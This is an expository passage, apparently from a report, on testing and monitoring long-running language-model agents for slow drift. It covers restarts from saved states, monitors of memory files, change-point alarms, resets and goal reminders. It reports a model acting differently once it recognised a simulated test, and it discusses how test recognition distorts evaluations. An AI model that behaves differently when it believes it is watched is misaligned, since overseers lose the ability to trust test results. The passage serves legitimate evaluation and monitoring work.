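Magistrali and Shani applied more pressure by keeping six of the twelve agents committed to dismissal for either 5 or 30 rounds, then replacing them with ordinary agents. After 30 more rounds, the average chance of dismissal was 0.53 in both cases, close to where it had started. This is good evidence that the longer pressure had no lasting effect on the group's average in that scenario. But all the pressure was towards dismissal, so we can't tell from this experiment how the group would respond to pressure against it.

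### Starting late or from a different state

A test can begin in the middle of a long run. The investigator saves the agent's complete state at several points, starts multiple copies from each, and compares how often they fail over the same number of further steps. If copies from step 90,000 fail more often than copies from step 10,000, something in the state is getting worse with time. If the agent leaves the metastable state by chance, the failure rate should be the same at every age.

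A test can start ten copies from each of ten saved points in a run of 100,000 messages, and run each copy for 1,000 messages. This costs about as much as the original run but takes hours instead of weeks, because the copies can run in parallel. But all 100 copies share one history, so if the original run happened to start well, none of them will show what follows a bad start. Using ten original runs would solve much of this problem. It would cost about ten times as much but take no extra days, because those runs can also run in parallel.

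Instead of waiting for an agent to build up a long history, a tester can save time by writing one that looks like it comes from late in a run, or by giving the agent a drifted history from another model. In the trading simulation, inheriting a drifted history led some otherwise steady models astray. But an invented history may lack the small mistakes and half-finished jobs that a real one accumulates. The model may also treat text it would never have written as a sign that something is odd. A failure from such a start shows that a dangerous state exists, but not how often the agent would reach it unaided.

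Testers can also locate a boundary without a long wait by varying the initial state. Zhang and colleagues started communities with between 3 and 33 residents and measured the average change in population at each size. The sizes at which the average change is zero are estimates of the equilibria. Communities just above the unstable equilibrium tend to grow, and those just below it tend to shrink. Testers could do the same with an agent by varying, for example, the share of errors in its recent history.

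This method treats one number as the whole state. Two communities of twelve may have quite different prospects if one has savings and the other has many agents that have just attacked each other. Each added variable also multiplies the number of runs needed. Five levels of error, five lengths of notes file and four kinds of unfinished work make 100 starting states, and each needs enough runs to measure a rate.

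### Watching slow stores

Many of the failures described so far built up outside the output that people were checking. The Q-learners behaved steadily while their lagging estimates changed, and the GPT-5-mini town stayed calm while its agents' energy ran down. A monitor should therefore record whatever persists from one step to the next and changes slowly, such as memory files, unfinished tasks, account balances and the agent's own code.

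Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, show how much a poor choice of measure can cost. They consider an observer whose measure mixes the variable that is losing stability with other fluctuations that stay the same. The observed variance is

A/√|m| + B

where A sets the contribution of the critical variable and B is the constant contribution of everything else. Suppose that the alarm goes off when the total variance has risen by half. If B is zero, this happens 56 per cent of the way to the bifurcation. If B at first makes up nine tenths of the variance, it happens 97 per cent of the way there. The researchers conclude that the absence of a warning doesn't rule out an approaching transition.

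Monitoring the right variable can sometimes give warning of a sudden change, even under constant conditions. *Analysis of long-term transients and detection of early warning signs* (2021) studied a model of three species whose numbers fluctuate mildly for a long time before a sudden outbreak, although no parameter changes. A warning was very hard to find in the time series, but it became possible when the observer tracked one variable for as long as another stayed above a threshold. *Analysis of long transients and detection of early warning signals of extinction* (2022) found an early sign of extinction in related models. Both results depended on having the equations, which nobody has for a language-model agent.

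Storing a daily copy of an agent's files costs very little, but interpreting them is difficult. A notes file can double in size without affecting the agent's behaviour, while one wrong sentence in it can change that behaviour. Watching more measures also produces more false alarms. If twenty independent measures each have a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm per day, there will be at least one false alarm on about 18 per cent of days.

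A better use of the copies is to load each day's files into a fresh agent in a sandbox and give it the same tasks every time. Any trend in the answers comes from the files, because the tasks and the model stay the same. This could catch a slow change before it affects the agent's real work, if the tasks depend on the part of the files that is changing. It would miss changes outside the files, such as a supplier's growing distrust of the agent.

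An operator with many copies of an agent can also compare the copies. Bandara, Yu and Masuda (2026), in *Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks*, simulated networks of connected units under slowly changing conditions. They subtracted each unit's own early average from its current value, then measured how widely the results spread. As a network approached its tipping point, this spread rose much more consistently than the spread of the raw values, and it remained useful with 80 per cent of the units left out.

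These units were connected, and copies of an agent may never interact. Still, a similar comparison might work for a bottleneck with weak noise. When m = 0.0001, two copies that pass through a short time apart are closest together at x = 0. By the time the gap between them has grown tenfold, both are near x = 0.03 and have about 32 time units left. The operator would have to compare copies of the same age, and ordinary randomness in a language model could easily hide the widening gap.

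### Detecting a change once it has happened

If no warning is possible, the operator can at least try to notice the change quickly. Change-point detection is used to find when the statistics of a record shift. One standard method keeps a running score that rises with every error, falls slightly with every success and never drops below zero. An alarm goes off when the score passes a threshold.

The delay before an alarm depends mainly on how large the change is. Suppose an agent normally makes errors on 1 per cent of steps, and the operator accepts an average of one false alarm per 10,000 steps. If the error rate jumps to 50 per cent, the alarm comes after about six steps. If it rises to 5 per cent, the alarm comes after about 220 steps, and an agent that sends messages or moves money can do a lot of damage by then. These figures assume that somebody can tell at once whether each step was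 an error.

A detected change may be harmless. Proverbio and colleagues found a change point in the temperature record of all ten hives, mostly in October, whether or not the colony later collapsed. A holiday or a new product could similarly produce a change point in an agent's record. The operator then has to check for outside causes and compare the agent with others that worked through the same period.

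*Agent Drift* proposes a monitor for language-model agents. It takes the first 20 interactions as the normal pattern and scores later behaviour over windows of 50 interactions. It raises an alarm when the score stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row. All the evidence for this monitor comes from simulations. The choice of baseline is also questionable, because an agent with an empty memory may behave unusually during its first 20 interactions, and the monitor could then report ordinary settling in as drift. If the operator keeps updating the baseline instead, a slow change becomes part of the normal pattern. Keeping one baseline from just after this early period and another from last week would help with both problems.

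### Resets and restated goals

Resetting an agent regularly is the simplest precaution, but whether it helps depends on why the steady phase ends. If every run passes through a bottleneck of about 5,000 steps, a full reset every 2,500 steps prevents the exit. If runs leave the steady phase by chance at a constant rate, a reset helps only if the agent has already left the good state. Resets can even do harm if runs are most likely to go wrong at the start. If 5 per cent of fresh starts go wrong at once, the chance of at least one bad start in ten is 40 per cent.

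Clearing an agent's message history does not reset its environment, as *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) points out. For example, an order the agent has placed still stands, but the restarted agent may no longer have a record of it. The framework also requires that the component diagnosing the problem be shielded from the content that misled the agent, and that irreversible actions be referred to a human.

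Magistrali and Shani compared three ways of ending the pressure on their groups. When they replaced the committed agents with new ones that had empty memories, all four runs ended close to their own starting level. When they turned the committed agents into ordinary ones and left the memories from the period of pressure in place, three of four runs did. When they removed the committed agents without replacing them, only one of four did. These results fit the idea that fresh memories help, but four runs per method are very few, and the removal left groups of only six agents, whose averages fluctuate more.

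Restating the goal is easier than a reset and keeps the agent's useful knowledge. Reminders reduced divergence in the work of Dongre and colleagues, and a firm instruction greatly reduced drift in the trading simulation. In the *Agent Drift* simulations, adding examples of early good behaviour to the prompt reduced drift by 70 per cent. Combining this with two other measures reduced it by 82 per cent but required 23 per cent more computation. A reminder is least likely to work when the agent already knows its goal and fails for another reason, as with the unsold stocks in the takeover experiments.

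Tests should include the same resets and reminders as the deployment. An evaluator who tests an agent with a reminder every ten steps learns little about how it will behave without reminders, and vice versa.

### Separating test recognition from duration

A model may act differently because it has recognised a test, as Claude Fable 5.2 did in the simulated vending business. This can distort measurements of how long a behaviour lasts, in either direction. An agent that spots the test early and behaves cautiously throughout will look more stable than it is. In a long test, clues such as customers who all write in the same style can accumulate until the agent changes its behaviour at, say, step 3,000, which would look like the end of a metastable state in the record. The clues can also disappear when the system shortens the agent's history.

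An evaluator can separate the two effects by varying both at once. Some runs would contain obvious signs of a test and others as few as possible. In each group, some copies would start fresh and others from a late state. If late copies fail more often than fresh ones by the same amount in both groups, recognition is an unlikely explanation. If the change comes sooner in runs with more signs of a test, recognition is probably involved.

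Bogdanov and colleagues used this kind of design for other questions. They crossed four factors, including the age the agent was told to adopt and whether it could see other agents' choices. This gave 64 combinations for each of eight models, with about 165 runs per combination. Crossing factors takes a lot of computation when the runs are long. Detecting a rise in failures from 10 to 20 per cent takes about 200 runs in each of two groups. Showing that a 10-point rise occurs with one set of clues and not with the other takes about 400 runs in each of four groups.

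The evaluator can also ask the agent whether it thinks it is in a test, but should ask a separate copy, because asking the main one would plant the idea. Repeating this every few hundred steps shows whether suspicion grows before the behaviour changes. However, a model can fail to mention a suspicion that affects its actions, or mention one that has no effect on them.

It is probably impossible to remove every clue that a simulation is a test, so records from real deployments are a useful check. If agents behave alike in the test and in deployment over their first 1,000 steps, the test's results for later steps are more credible, though an agent might still recognise the test at step 2,000.

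### Reporting the longest run

An evaluator should state the longest run tested and limit the claim to that length. In one condition of Magistrali and Shani's study, agents could read one another's reasons, and none of four groups reached sustained dismissal within 20 rounds of pressure. In another set of four groups, which ran for 60 rounds, three reached it, two of them at rounds 39 and 50. An evaluator who saw only the 20-round runs might have concluded that visible reasons prevent sustained dismissal.

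Predicting the rest of a run from its beginning is not yet a substitute for running it in full. Kong and colleagues used the first 50 rounds of their conversations to predict how far from the starting point each would level off over 1,000 rounds. The average error was 0.060. The actual levels had a standard deviation of 0.056, so guessing their mean every time would have done about as well.

It is easy to state how long a test ran, but a single number can mislead. If one run lasted 10,000 steps and the other 99 lasted 500, the test is weak support for a claim about 10,000 steps. The report should give the number of runs that reached each length, the state they started from, the unit of length, and any resets. For example, an evaluator could write that 40 runs with an empty notes file reached 2,000 tool calls without a false statement to a customer, and that six of them continued to 10,000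 calls, by which point one had failed. A buyer who plans to leave the agent running for a year can then see that nobody has tested it for that long.
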